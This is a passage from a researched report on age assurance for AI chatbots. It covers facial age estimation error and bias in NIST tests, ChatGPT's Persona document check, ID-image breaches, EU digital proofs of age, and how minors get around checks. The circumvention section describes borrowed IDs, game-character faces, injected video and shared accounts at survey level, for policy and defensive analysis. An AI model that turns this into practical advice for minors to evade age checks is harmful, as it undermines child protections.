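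The software consistently overestimates the ages of some of these people. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, always holding the camera in the same way, and NIST bought 1,991 of the pictures. All six of the first prototypes typically overestimated his age by around five years and rarely underestimated it. The estimates also varied from day to day, with a standard deviation of more than two years even for the steadiest algorithm.

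A 17-year-old boy whom the software treats in the same way might receive estimates that centre on 22, with a standard deviation of two years. He would then pass a threshold of 25 on about 7% of attempts, and he may try again the next day. Averaging several video frames would reduce some of the daily variation but would not correct the five-year overestimate.

A buffer that looks generous can therefore be too small. To keep the pass rate for 17-year-olds down to 1%, the model needs a threshold of just over 24, but the six prototypes of 2024 needed thresholds between 29 and 33. By August 2025 the best entries had come closer to the model. At a threshold of 28, Idemia's latest algorithm let through 0.7% of 17-year-olds and Regula's let through 0.5%. A high threshold also inconveniences adults well past their teens. Rijo notes that raising one first-round product's threshold from 25 to 31 increased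 the share of adults who needed another check from 8.2% to 19.9%.

### Sex, region of birth and the charge of bias

NIST's results support the common objection that facial estimation works less well for women and for people from some ethnic groups. In the first report, every algorithm had a higher mean absolute error for women than for men aged 18 to 30 on the police and office photographs, and four of the six let through markedly more girls than boys. At a threshold of 25, Yoti's first prototype passed 9.0% of girls aged 14 to 17 and 1.2% of boys. Neurotechnology's algorithm passed more boys (24.8%) than girls (17.8%).

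NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. The most extreme result in the first report was again from Neurotechnology, whose prototype let through 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa but 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. Software with a gap that large gives one group of children little protection while working tolerably for another.

Most of the differences are now smaller. The next table gives the August 2025 pass rates of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25, for three of the six regions.

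| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, second entry | 3% | 1.3% | 3% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Cognitec | 8% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Innovatrics, second entry | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Jumio | 25% | 10% | 16% | 4% | 1.9% | 11% |

The samples are fairly small, and the margins of error for East African girls are two to four percentage points, but the choice of supplier clearly makes a large difference. A 17-year-old girl from East Africa was about eight times as likely to pass with Jumio's software as with Idemia's. A low average can also hide a high pass rate for one group. Innovatrics passed a respectable 4.8% of 17-year-olds overall, but 17% of these girls.

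Results from 2026 continue the trend. In February, ROC's new algorithm had a mean absolute error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any submission, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In the May update, the newest entries had smaller demographic gaps, and Innovatrics reduced its mean absolute error to below 3.5 years for East Africans of both sexes. Mean absolute error measures only the average size of errors, not how many East African girls Innovatrics' newest software still wrongly estimates to be old enough.

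A developer can also reduce the problem for one group but not another. Between its first and second entries, Neurotechnology cut the pass rate for 17-year-old West African boys from 84% to 10%. The rate for East Asian boys barely changed, from 36% to 37%, which left them among the groups its newer software protects least.

Bias in age estimation causes two kinds of error, though objections usually concentrate on one. When software overestimates a group's ages, more of its minors pass and fewer of its adults face a second check. Underestimating them sends more adults to a second check. At a threshold of 25, ROC's first prototype passed 26% of 18-year-old women from West Africa and 0.7% of 18-year-old men from Eastern Europe. This was unfair to both groups, because more 17-year-olds in the first group passed and nearly all the 18-year-olds in the second had to provide more evidence. Setting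 a different threshold for each group would even this out, but the operator would have to ask users for their sex and ethnicity, which is intrusive, and users could easily lie.

On current figures, bias is a reason to reject particular products and to demand results for each group, but not to reject the method. But NIST's six regions leave out the Americas, western Europe and Australia. NIST avoided countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, such as the United States, Britain and France, because a person's birthplace reveals little about their ethnicity there. Many chatbot operators have most of their customers in these countries and would need their own test. Whatever the test finds, some users will get a wrong estimate because of how their face looks, and they need another way to prove their age.

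### Poor photographs

Most of the figures above come from pictures taken in an office, with proper lighting, a plain background and no glasses. The border photographs are closer to those a tired user would take late at night. An officer takes them in a hurry with a webcam, the traveller's head is often turned, and the face can be too dark. They average 38 pixels between the eyes, compared with 69 in the visa photographs.

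Most of the software passed more minors when the photographs were worse. When Incode's first prototype was given border photographs instead of office ones, the share of boys aged 14 to 17 who passed an age threshold of 25 rose from 0.6% to 6.5%, and the share of girls from 3.3% to 17.7%. Yoti's pass rates rose from 1.2% to 10.3% for boys and from 9.0% to 19.6% for girls. Unissey's software did slightly better on the border photographs, which helps to explain why the rankings change. For 17-year-olds, the lowest pass rate in the first report was 13.0% on border photographs and 4.7% on office ones.

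Small changes in a person's expression or appearance can also change the estimate. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the prototypes on a 60-second phone video of a team member. The estimates varied even while he sat nearly still, and they varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned. They also tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses. In the border set, four of the six algorithms made larger errors for people in glasses than for the same people without them.

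An app can control some of these conditions by asking users to remove their glasses, face the camera, keep a neutral expression and find better light. A modern phone camera is also much sharper than a border webcam. NIST does not test such guided sessions, in which a person can try again, and it does not test make-up, disguises or other tricks. Its results could therefore understate accuracy for honest users and overstate it for dishonest ones.

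### What a face can settle

A face is good evidence of age when the two ages to be distinguished are far apart. For example, a threshold of 21 is halfway between a child of 12 and an adult of 30. With a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, each of them would fall on the wrong side of it about 0.2% of the time under the model. Real errors are larger than the model predicts, as the 17-year-olds showed, but an operator could still rely on a decent product to tell these two apart.

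No threshold reliably separates 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. Even at 17.5, which balances the errors between the two ages, the model misclassifies about 44% of each group, little better than chance. Adding a buffer catches more minors only by flagging more adults.

Lower age thresholds are no easier to apply. A law that treats users differently at 16, as California's does for some settings, requires an operator to separate people only a year or two apart. In the model, a 14-year-old passes as 16 about 26% of the time. Mean absolute errors for ages 13 to 16 in NIST's first report ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years, so most of those prototypes would have done worse. According to Rijo, Ofcom has acknowledged that current techniques separate adults from under-18s reasonably well, but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

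Facial estimation therefore works best as a quick check for people who are clearly adults. In the model, a 30-year-old passes a threshold of 25 about 94% of the time and needs no further check. It works badly as the only way to appeal an age prediction, because the adults a prediction model flags are often in their late teens or early twenties, and the buffer stops people of that age. Even with Idemia's software, the 20-year-old woman has about a 90% chance of failing the selfie check, and would then need evidence that records her date of birth.

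## Checking identity documents and digital proofs of age

A passport or driving licence records a date of birth, so it can distinguish someone who turned 18 last week from someone who will turn 18 next week. It also carries a name, a portrait and often an address, none of which an operator needs to treat a user as an adult. Most privacy objections to document checks concern this extra information, and newer digital proofs leave it out.

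### ChatGPT's document check, step by step

An adult whom ChatGPT has placed in its teen version can appeal through Persona, an American identity-checking firm. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document (such as a driving licence) or both, depending on the country.

1. She photographs the licence. The picture must clearly show her full name, date of birth and portrait, but she may cover the licence number.
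2. Software tests whether the licence is genuine. Such software typically compares the layout and typefaces with those of real licences and looks for signs of editing.
3. The software reads her date of birth.
4. She takes a live selfie, and Persona compares it with the portrait.
5. Persona sends OpenAI her date of birth, but neither image. ChatGPT then lifts the teen protections and stops running age prediction on her account.
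6. Persona deletes the images within seven days.

Some tests of whether a document is genuine use simple arithmetic. The lines of code at the foot of a passport's photo page include the date of birth, followed by a check digit. The issuer calculates this digit by multiplying the six digits of the date by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1, adding the results and keeping the last digit of the total. For someone born on March 8, 2009, which the passport writes as 090308, the total is 56 and the check digit is 6. If a 17-year-old changes the year to 2007, the total falls to 50 and the check digit should be 0. The rule is public, so a careful forger will change the check digit too. A passport's chip is much harder to alter because the issuing government signs its contents cryptographically, but an ordinary photograph of the passport doesn't capture the chip's data.

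A date of birth gives OpenAI more information than confirmation that a user is over 18 would. With it, OpenAI can move a verified 17-year-old's account out of the teen version on their 18th birthday without another check.

In Italy, users must pass a check to keep their access, while elsewhere a flagged adult can usually ignore the invitation to verify and keep using the teen version. Persona may ask users in Italy for both a selfie and a document. An earlier version of the rule, quoted by PC Gamer, gave users 60 days before "certain features" stopped working. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* now describes accounts deactivated because their owners missed the deadline. The owners can recover them through a separate check by Stripe, a payments company. This doesn't lift the teen protections, so adults who want those removed must also verify through Persona.

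### Why an exact method still fails

A date of birth has no margin of error, so a document check needs no buffer. The woman's licence is enough to establish her age if the software accepts it.

The software may reject a genuine document because of glare, a worn surface or a blurred photograph. It may also fail to match the portrait to the user's face, especially if a 20-year-old's passport shows her at 14. A strict matching threshold turns away more people with old portraits, while a lenient one makes it easier to use a borrowed document, such as a sister's. OpenAI lets people who cannot take a selfie use a document instead, in which case there is presumably no live face to compare with the portrait.

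Small failure rates at each step of a document check add up. For illustration, suppose that image capture, document testing and face matching each wrongly reject 3% of honest adults. If the errors are independent, about 91% (0.97³) pass all three steps. If 5% of honest adults have no suitable document, about 87% of the total can complete the check. Second attempts let some of the others through, but OpenAI limits the number of failed attempts and then refers users to its support staff. Neither of its help pages gives a failure rate. An operator choosing a supplier should ask what share of honest adults complete the check, by country and document type, and how many forgeries the check catches.

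Letting people try again does not help those who have no identity documents. A passport costs money, and a driving licence usually requires lessons and a test that cost more, so adults with low incomes are less likely to have either. Young adults may not have needed one yet. The operator needs the ownership rate among 18- to 24-year-olds, broken down by income, because the national rate mostly reflects people over 30, who can usually pass an age check with a selfie.

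The vendors' trade association, AVPA (2026), argues that people are excluded when a service offers only one method. It suggests alternatives such as payment cards, mobile-number checks and facial estimation, with a professional vouching for the person as a last resort. This works well for a 60-year-old whose passport has expired, but much less well for a 19-year-old with no passport, licence or credit card. Vouching may be the younger user's only option, and few operators will want to run it for millions of accounts.

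### Leaked documents

Images submitted for age checks can remain stored even when a service has promised to delete them, as happened at the chat platform Discord. Discord said it deleted these images directly after confirming a user's age. But when the automated check failed, users could send identity documents to its staff for manual review, according to Computing's *Discord breach sparks privacy fears as proof-of-age IDs leak through third-party provider*. In 2025, hackers accessed material of this kind through an outside contractor, which Discord named as 5CA, according to Fortune (2026).

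Discord said that about 70,000 users might have had photographs of their identity documents exposed. According to SecurityWeek, the hackers claimed to have taken 2,185,151 photographs. They also obtained names, email addresses, billing information and messages to support staff. One figure counts people and the other counts images, but that alone would not explain such a large gap. Even on Discord's figure, the people most exposed were those who had submitted documents at the company's request after the automatic check failed them.

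An operator has to apply its deletion rule to appeals, support messages and contractors' systems too. Appeals are the hardest because a reviewer needs to keep the document image until the dispute is over.

### The criticism of Persona

In February 2026, three security researchers found that Persona had exposed *source maps* on a test website. These files turn the compressed code that runs in a browser back into readable form. Biometric Update, citing the security company Malwarebytes, reports that the researchers found 269 possible checks. Persona's software could do things that aren't needed to learn whether someone is 18, such as comparing faces with watchlists and searching for negative news coverage in 14 categories.

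Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, says in *Post-incident review* that the test site held no customer data and that a browser downloads the same code, in compressed form, whenever someone uses Persona. Harris says the company closed the site 24 minutes after its security team learned of the researchers' post, but admits that it had no clear policy on source maps and had underestimated how the exposure would look. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) reports that Persona also said none of its customers uses all 269 checks and that it does not work with any federal agency. It may later work with one, since Harris says the company is seeking FedRAMP, the security authorisation cloud companies need to serve the US government.

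This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Persona leaked people's data, although most of the evidence comes from Persona itself. It is a weaker answer to questions about what the software does with people's faces. One of the researchers, vmfunc, complained that the chief executive's first email addressed neither the name "openai-watchlistdb" nor the 18 questions in their post. In other emails, reported by the conservative outlet The Blaze, Persona said OpenAI does not use Persona's biometric watchlists or its screening for politically exposed people. Persona also said it keeps data for at most three years.

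The three-year retention period and OpenAI's seven-day period can both be accurate, because Persona says its customers control deletion. OpenAI chose the seven-day setting, and another chatbot company using Persona might keep passports for much longer. A buyer should confirm that setting and ask for a list of every check that is switched on.

### A name attached to a conversation

A stolen passport image can lead to identity theft, and one held by a chatbot service can also link a person's legal name to what they have told the chatbot. Someone who steals chats stored under a username first has to work out who wrote them. If the account record includes a name from a passport, the thief immediately knows who wrote about an affair, an illness or a suicide attempt, and can blackmail them. A court can demand the same record, and a buyer may acquire it if the company is sold, as in the sale of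 Character.AI. On an app for sexual role-play, a list of people who passed the age check could be damaging even without their messages.

OpenAI's arrangement lowers this risk because OpenAI never receives the document. Many users can still be identified because they pay by card or sign up with an email address that contains their name. But many others do neither, and a document check should not identify them. The operator can store only the result, the method and the date, and give the checking firm a random reference number instead of a username.

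### Banks and payment cards

A bank has usually checked its customers' identities already. In an open-banking check, users log in to their bank and allow it to confirm that they are over 18. A credit card check is less direct and works only where banks refuse the cards to minors, as in Britain. Debit cards don't work as proof of age because many children have them.

Credit card and bank login checks do not require a picture of a passport, but the bank may learn which service the customer is using, and card numbers are also a target for thieves. Someone can pass either check with a borrowed card or login. Credit card checks also exclude adults whom banks have turned down for a card, many of whom are young or poor.

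### Proving only "over 18"

With a digital proof of age, an *issuer* checks a person's age once and gives them a signed credential for their phone. In the EU's scheme, each member state designates issuers, which can include banks, post offices and digital identity providers, according to Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). To get the credential, people can scan a passport and take a selfie, log in with a national electronic identity, use an app that has already identified them, or visit a counter. Visiting a counter is easier for people who struggle with cameras, but they still have to prove who they are.

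The European Commission's *How It Works* explains that the credential contains an entry such as "age_over_18: true" but no name or date of birth. When a service asks for proof, the user approves the request and the app presents the credential. The service then checks the issuer's digital signature against a list of authorised issuers, which it downloads every few hours. It doesn't have to contact the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn which service the user is accessing.

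However, each credential has a unique signature. If the woman showed the same credential to a companion app and a gambling site, the two companies could compare signatures and learn that they share a customer. To prevent this, the phone receives credentials in batches and uses each one only once.

Single-use credentials stop two services from matching their records of a user, but a service could still identify the user by cooperating with the issuer. *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, by the European digital rights group EDRi, points out that the issuer could recognise a signature or timestamp it had created and trace it back to the user. This objection is technically sound, and a court order could compel such cooperation.

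### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A *zero-knowledge proof* deals with this problem by letting the phone prove that it holds a valid credential without handing over the signature. EFF describes the classic form as a commitment, a challenge and an answer. The toy version below uses numbers far too small to be secure.

The phone has a secret number, x = 6. Everyone knows the public number y = 8, which is the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23. With very large numbers, nobody could feasibly work back from y to x.

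1. The phone picks a random number, k = 3, and sends t = 10, the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23. This is the commitment.
2. The service replies with a random challenge, c = 4.
3. The phone calculates k + c × x = 27 and subtracts 22, because powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps here. It sends s = 5.
4. The service checks that 5ˢ and t × yᶜ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 20, so it accepts the proof.

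A phone without x could prepare a matching t and s only by guessing the challenge in advance. The service cannot recover x because it does not have the random value k that hides it.

An age proof shows that the phone holds an unexpired credential, signed by an authorised issuer, that gives an age over 18. Exchanging several messages would be slow, so in practice the phone sends only one. It derives the challenge from its own commitment with a hash function, which turns data into an unpredictable number. The proof should also include a fresh number from the service, or somebody could copy the proof and reuse it.

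| Method | What the operator receives | What another party could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Persona's check for ChatGPT | Date of birth | Persona sees the document and the selfie |
| Bank check | Confirmation that the customer is over 18 | The bank may learn which service asked |
| Single-use credential | "Over 18" and a unique signature | The issuer can trace the user if the operator shares the signature |
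| Zero-knowledge proof | "Over 18" | The proof contains nothing that the issuer can match |

Private suppliers are working on the same problem. Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026) describes a way to separate issuing a proof from using it, so that the company can charge for each check without knowing which service received the proof.

### Privacy makes resale harder to detect

An adult could try to sell proofs of age to teenagers. The EU's design makes this harder when someone opens a website on a laptop and approves the request on a phone. In the main version, the two devices must be close enough to connect by Bluetooth, so a seller in another city cannot simply approve a buyer's request. The credential is also tied to a cryptographic key on the phone, so a copy without the key should not work.

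None of this stops a brother in the same room from approving the request. Strong privacy also makes large-scale lending harder to spot, because one adult could admit 100 teenagers unnoticed if no one can tell that the proofs came from the same phone. An issuer of single-use credentials can notice someone who keeps asking for new batches, but a zero-knowledge proof can hide repeated use of the same credential unless the designers add a limit. A chatbot operator can periodically ask for a fresh proof, which makes lending more tedious but also bothers honest adults.

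### The EU's app and wallets in late 2026

The European Commission presented its age verification app in April 2026, but most of what it published is technical specifications and sample code that each country can adapt. In November, the *EU Age Verification Blueprint* still listed seven countries as piloting it: Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain. The Commission had just added instructions for testing with the Danish and French versions.

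A Commission recommendation of April 29 asks every member state to have at least one compliant age verification solution by December 31, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Sets the Clock on Age Verification*. The Commission cannot enforce that date, but member states must by law offer residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of the year. PPC Land reports uneven progress on the wallets. A wallet can hold many official credentials, while the age app holds only proofs of age. The Commission designed the two to work together.

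The EU's proposed Kids Act could make digital proofs of age much more important for chatbots. The Act would extend age checks to AI services and treat digital wallets as the long-term method, according to *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026). The member states and the European Parliament still have to approve the Act.

Critics doubt that the apps are as private as zero-knowledge proofs could make them. In April, Biometric Update reported that the proofs were ready to activate on Android but unfinished for iPhones. In August, EFF wrote that they worked only in a demonstration version. It also described a researcher who had used a quickly built browser extension to reuse one "over 18" token without a fresh check. That flaw is in the app rather than in zero-knowledge proofs, but it could still let minors through.

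EDRi objected in September that the specifications only recommended zero-knowledge proofs. The European Commission had announced in August that a revised version made them mandatory, with the ordinary credential as a fallback. The revision only partly answers the objection, because any service or phone that uses the fallback makes tracing possible again, and a new specification does not update the apps that people have already installed. The revision also includes a check that an app is authentic before an issuer gives it credentials, which should make fake apps less useful.

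EFF also warns that the issuer could track every use of a credential. This concern applies more to systems that contact the issuer at each login than to the EU's, where the phone receives its credentials in advance. EFF also warns that a government could press an issuer to cut someone off. This is harder to dismiss, because an issuer can refuse to renew credentials without knowing which websites the person visits.

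More than 400 security and privacy researchers have signed a statement opposing the wide use of age checks, partly because a central system invites surveillance and attack. AVPA replies that the researchers judge the whole idea by its worst designs, and that a decentralised system can confirm an age without creating a new identity database. The EU's blueprint supports AVPA's claim that such a design is possible, but governments may not build it faithfully. EDRi notes that several governments do not intend to follow the Commission's specifications and that Denmark's app contains closed code, which outsiders cannot inspect.

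According to TechRadar's *The EU’s age verification app has a privacy problem*, the cryptographer Bart Preneel is more concerned about people the app would exclude. Zero-knowledge proofs cannot help someone who has no papers to show an issuer or no suitable phone. The scheme's detailed rules are also unfinished, according to the European Commission's *Threat Model*. For now, a chatbot operator can offer the app in countries where it works, but its European users will also need other ways to prove their age.

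## How users get around age checks

NIST's error rates apply to people who look into the camera as asked, but some users don't. Even with more accurate software, a 15-year-old can deceive an age check with someone else's face or identity documents, or avoid it by signing out or choosing another chatbot.

### What each technique demands

Giving a false date of birth takes no skill, money or help, and an 8-year-old can do it in seconds. Changing an age that a parent has entered on a phone is harder, so a child is more likely to switch to another device.

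A teenager needs a willing adult or a convincing fake to pass a face check, and the adult may well be easier to find. Ofcom notes that a parent or older sibling may complete a check for a child, which facial age estimation cannot detect.

A teenager can try to get past a document check with an adult's ID or a forged licence. If the software also compares the ID photo with a live selfie, the teenager must closely resemble the ID's owner or get the owner to take the selfie. A forged licence must pass tests for editing and wrong typefaces.

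Age prediction relies on evidence gathered over time, so a teenager who wants to get around it has to write like an adult for weeks, or open a fresh account and use it before the model has enough evidence. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) gives the delay in gathering evidence as the reason prediction cannot enforce a minimum age. An operator can remove the advantage of a fresh account by keeping the teen settings on until the model has good evidence that the user is an adult. A teenager who never mentions school to a general assistant gives up help with homework, but one who writes like an adult on a companion app may give up nothing, since people there often pretend to be someone else.

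Children rank the methods in much the same order. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 2,299 UK children aged 11 to 17, commissioned by the British government. Among those who had come across each method, 86% thought uploading an identity document was effective at keeping out people their age, compared with 73% for face checks and 50% for entering a date of birth.

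### How many try, and how many succeed

In the same survey, 39% of the children said they had got around an age check at least once, and another 14% had tried without success. About three quarters of those who had tried had therefore succeeded, but the question covered tick boxes and birth dates as well as selfies and documents. Of the children who had pretended to be older, 45% said they had given a false date of birth, 11% had used a parent's or relative's identification, 6% a disguise or altered image, and 5% someone else's identification.

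In an Ofcom survey, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get around age checks that involve a payment card, photo ID or face scan, but only 5% said they had done so in the previous 12 months. Some children are reluctant to admit this to a researcher, so the true figure may be higher.

Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act*, published in May 2026, reports that 32% of children had bypassed an age check, with 13% entering a false birth date and 9% using someone else's login. AVPA's *Response to Internet Matters report* argues that these figures are less alarming than they look, because the most common method, a false birth date, works only when nobody verifies the answer. AVPA has an interest in this argument, but Ofcom's 5% figure supports it. The borrowed logins are harder to dismiss because they can get a child past any kind of check.

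In a widely reported case from the Internet Matters research, a mother caught her 12-year-old son drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and a face check then estimated his age as 15, according to Euronews (2026). The moustache may not have caused the error. Errors of that size were common at around his age in NIST's tests, so the software could easily have made the same mistake with his bare face. He would still have failed a check that required users to be 18.

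Australian children gave similar answers after the minimum age of 16 took effect. Of the 357 in eSafety's follow-up survey who still had a restricted account, 12% had used a trick such as make-up or another person's ID, 10.9% had a parent's help, and 8.5% had opened a new account after losing one. The platform had got their age wrong, according to 18.2%, which is an error rather than evasion. The 12% who used a trick were about 43 children, or 5% of the 803 surveyed.

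### Video-game faces and liveness tests

After British services introduced face checks in 2025, images of an adult character from a video game could reportedly fool the checks on Reddit and Discord. BILETA, an association of British and Irish technology law academics, drew Ofcom's attention to the reports. AVPA told Ofcom that such attacks were low in volume and typically succeeded only where a service had switched off or weakened its safeguards, and that social media posts help copycats. The claim about safeguards serves the interests of AVPA's members, but Ofcom did find services without them. Two of the four dating services it examined had no liveness check when they answered its questions.

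A fake face can reach age-check software in two ways. In a *presentation attack*, someone holds a photograph, mask or screen in front of a working camera. In an *injection attack*, someone feeds the software video that did not come from the camera. Liveness checks that analyze depth, skin texture or movement mainly address presentation attacks. Detecting injected video also requires checking its source, because a good synthetic face can look alive.

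A useful test measures both the share of fakes that the check accepts and the share of live people it rejects. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the usual standard for such tests, treats each kind of fake separately. Even if a check stops all 150 masks presented in a laboratory test, its true acceptance rate for masks could still be as high as 2%. At that rate, a teenager who made 20 independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of getting through. Allowing unlimited attempts therefore removes much of the benefit of a good liveness check.

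Australia's official 2025 trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings* says that tools exist to counter AI-generated fakes, forged documents and VPNs, but this does not show how often those tools fail. The trial's conclusions are disputed. Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the final report on Australia’s Age Assurance Technology Trial* says the final report is unequivocal that age assurance can work privately and effectively, but also reports pushback from academics. John Pane, who chairs a digital rights group, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over its preliminary report. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* says the evidence contradicted some of that report's claims. A buyer should ask the vendor for both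 error rates, the number of attacks behind them, and whether the test included injected video.

### VPNs, and adults who avoid checks

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's internet traffic through another computer, which can make the user appear to be in another country. This gets the user past an age check only if the service has different rules in different places, so VPNs do little to help users avoid a check that a chatbot operator applies everywhere.

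Ofcom now estimates that daily users of VPN apps in the UK rose from 1.2 million before July 25, 2025, to 2.2 million. Earlier figures from another supplier, which BMG Research still quotes, showed a jump to about 1.5 million and then a fall to 900,000 by November. In the newer data, the increase has lasted. These data do not show how many of the extra users are children.

Surveys suggest that many of these VPN users are adults. Internet Matters found no rise in children's VPN use after the checks began, and only 16% of children who had used a VPN said they used it for restricted adult content. In October 2025, 4% of British parents told Ofcom that their child had started using a VPN in the previous three months. In March 2026, a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used one in the previous six months, but only 5% had done so to reach content or features meant for older people. BMG Research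 got a higher figure, 10%, when it asked whether children had ever changed their apparent location to get past an age check.

Adults also avoid age checks, often because of privacy concerns. In an Ofcom survey of pornography users aged 16 and over, 96% of those who had declined to prove their age cited concerns about personal data, as did 96% of those who had found a way around doing so. Evasion figures that do not separate adults from children therefore exaggerate how many minors get through. The survey findings also suggest that an operator could reduce evasion by adults if it collected less data, which would make the remaining evasion easier to interpret.

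### Signing out, sharing an account and running a model at home

Children can still use some platforms after losing their accounts. In Australia, 13% of the children in eSafety's survey had an account on a restricted platform before the law took effect but none three months later. Most of this group (10% of all the children surveyed) still used such a platform without an account of their own, and the rest (3%) had stopped. Overall use of restricted platforms fell from 85.9% to 81.5%, a much smaller drop than in account ownership.

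The same gap exists for chatbots that answer signed-out visitors. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, an August 2026 article for Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. They also ask whether a teenager reminded to do their own homework could get the answer in a logged-out session.

Sharing an account defeats even a perfect age check, because the check establishes one person's age at one moment. ChatGPT stops running age prediction on an account once an adult proves her age, so it will not detect her 14-year-old brother if he starts using the account. The same problem arises when a teenager buys an account from an adult. eSafety and BMG Research do not include buying accounts among the methods they list, so their surveys do not show how common it is.

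A teenager can also avoid hosted services by running an openly available model at home. This takes a reasonably powerful computer and some patience. No operator is then there to check the user's age or respond to a conversation about suicide.

### Where excluded users went

The most direct evidence on displacement comes from pornography sites, where Ofcom recorded children's behaviour instead of surveying them. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it monitored the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, and 8% of them visited a pornography site. Half of those who did visited only sites with age checks, and the rest reached sites that displayed pornography without a check. One 14-year-old boy had visited only PornHub in an earlier round of the study, but he visited 25 different sites in this round, after PornHub had introduced checks.

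Ofcom followed 17 pornography sites that never introduced age checks, and ten of them gained visitors. One grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. These figures cover all visitors, including adults.

Of the children BMG Research questioned, 37% said they had deliberately picked a website, app or game because it had no age check, and 34% said they had picked one because its check was easy to get around. Among those who chose a service without a check, 38% were looking for chat or messaging apps.

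In Australia, the share of children using messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3% within three months of the new law, and use of Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots. It cautions that children's tastes may have changed for other reasons. The survey also had no comparison group, because everyone in it lived under the same law.

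This evidence is of limited use for predicting how teenagers will respond to losing a companion app. Users can easily switch from one pornography site to another, but a replacement chatbot has no history with the user. That may lead some teenagers to give up and others to try harder to regain access.

### Countermeasures and their costs

| Countermeasure | What it makes harder | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
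| Liveness check | Showing the camera a photograph, mask or screen | A slower check that some live users fail |
| Detection of injected video | Replacing the camera's images with fake ones | Closer inspection of the user's device, and rejection of some old or unusual ones |
| Limit on attempts | Trying until the software makes a mistake | Extra support for honest users with poor cameras |
| Repeat checks | Lending or selling an account | More fees, more personal data and more users who give up |
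| Teen settings for signed-out visitors | Signing out to escape restrictions | Adults lose anonymous access to the full service |
| Blocking VPNs | Appearing to be in another country | Loss of users who want a VPN for privacy |

Ofcom criticises services for relying on a single check and suggests that they consider repeating it, perhaps after a new login or suspicious behaviour. The fees are manageable for a large company. The services Ofcom analysed paid a median of about 6p per check, and none paid more than 30p on average. At 6p, checking a million adults every month would cost about £720,000 a year, compared with £60,000 for an annual check.

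Losing customers may cost a provider more than the repeated checks themselves. One pornography provider dropped digital identity checks after a week because users were abandoning a process it considered too long. Each repeated selfie or document check also creates another image that someone has to delete. Checking again only after a suspicious change in use would spare most adults the repeated checks, but it relies on a model to detect the change and will sometimes flag adults whose habits have changed.

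A cheaper option is to restrict signed-out use. Two of the four social media services that relied on age prediction told Ofcom that they hide sensitive content from all signed-out users. On a chatbot, such a rule burdens adults who don't want questions about their sexual health linked to an account.

Children who had got around age checks told BMG Research that they might be deterred by checks that are harder to beat (44%), a permanent ban (40%) or a message to their parents (39%), while 12% said nothing would stop them. These answers are predictions about their own behaviour. A ban also does little if the user can open another account. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* lists insufficient measures against new under-16 accounts as one concern.

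### Whom the friction stops

One adult told Ofcom that "teenagers will find a way around it", and some evidence supports this. About 12% of online 15- to 17-year-olds in the UK visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in May 2025, before the checks began, and the share was the same in December, after they had begun. The samples were small (193 and 118 teenagers), and several of the dating services Ofcom examined used face checks without a buffer, but the result still suggests that weak checks may achieve little. In Australia, 85% of the 13- to 15-year-olds in a YouGov survey still used social media daily after the minimum age took effect, according to Biometric Update.

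Other evidence suggests that friction does stop some children. Ofcom monitored five children who visited pornography sites before and after the checks began, and their visits to PornHub fell from 122 to eight. Five children are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the sites' total traffic also fell sharply. In Australia, account ownership fell even though platforms had not yet asked many children to confirm their age. This failure to use checks is not evidence that checks are useless.

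Younger children seem to get around age checks less often. In BMG Research's survey, 28% of 11- and 12-year-olds had done so, compared with 43% of older children. Part of the difference may be that they had fewer chances, since a quarter of the younger group had never encountered an age check. But younger children were also less likely to have used a VPN, and those who had were less likely to have set it up without help.

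Evasion does not make age checks pointless, but a more serious concern is that they mostly stop children who were only mildly interested. On a companion app, the most determined children may be those who are already attached to a character or in distress, and they may also become harder to help. Between eSafety's two surveys, the share of parents who did not know about their child's social media use rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Both concerns strengthen the case for applying suicide and self-harm safeguards to every user.

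## Setting thresholds, combining checks and testing the result

The error rates given so far mostly describe a single check, but a user may face several. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* distinguishes an age assurance *method*, such as a face scan, from the end-to-end *process*. The number of minors who reach the adult version depends on the whole process, including what happens to people who never take a second check.

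### A worked example

Suppose a general assistant has 1,000,000 accounts, and 10% of them belong to minors. A prediction model scores every account. Users it flags get the teen version, but they can appeal with a selfie and, if that fails, with an identity document. All of these inputs are hypothetical:

- The model catches 88% of minors and flags 5% of adults.
- Of the flagged minors, 20% try the face check and 2% of those pass. None gets past the document check.
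- Of the flagged adults, 80% try the face check. It clears 60% of them, and documents clear 90% of the rest.

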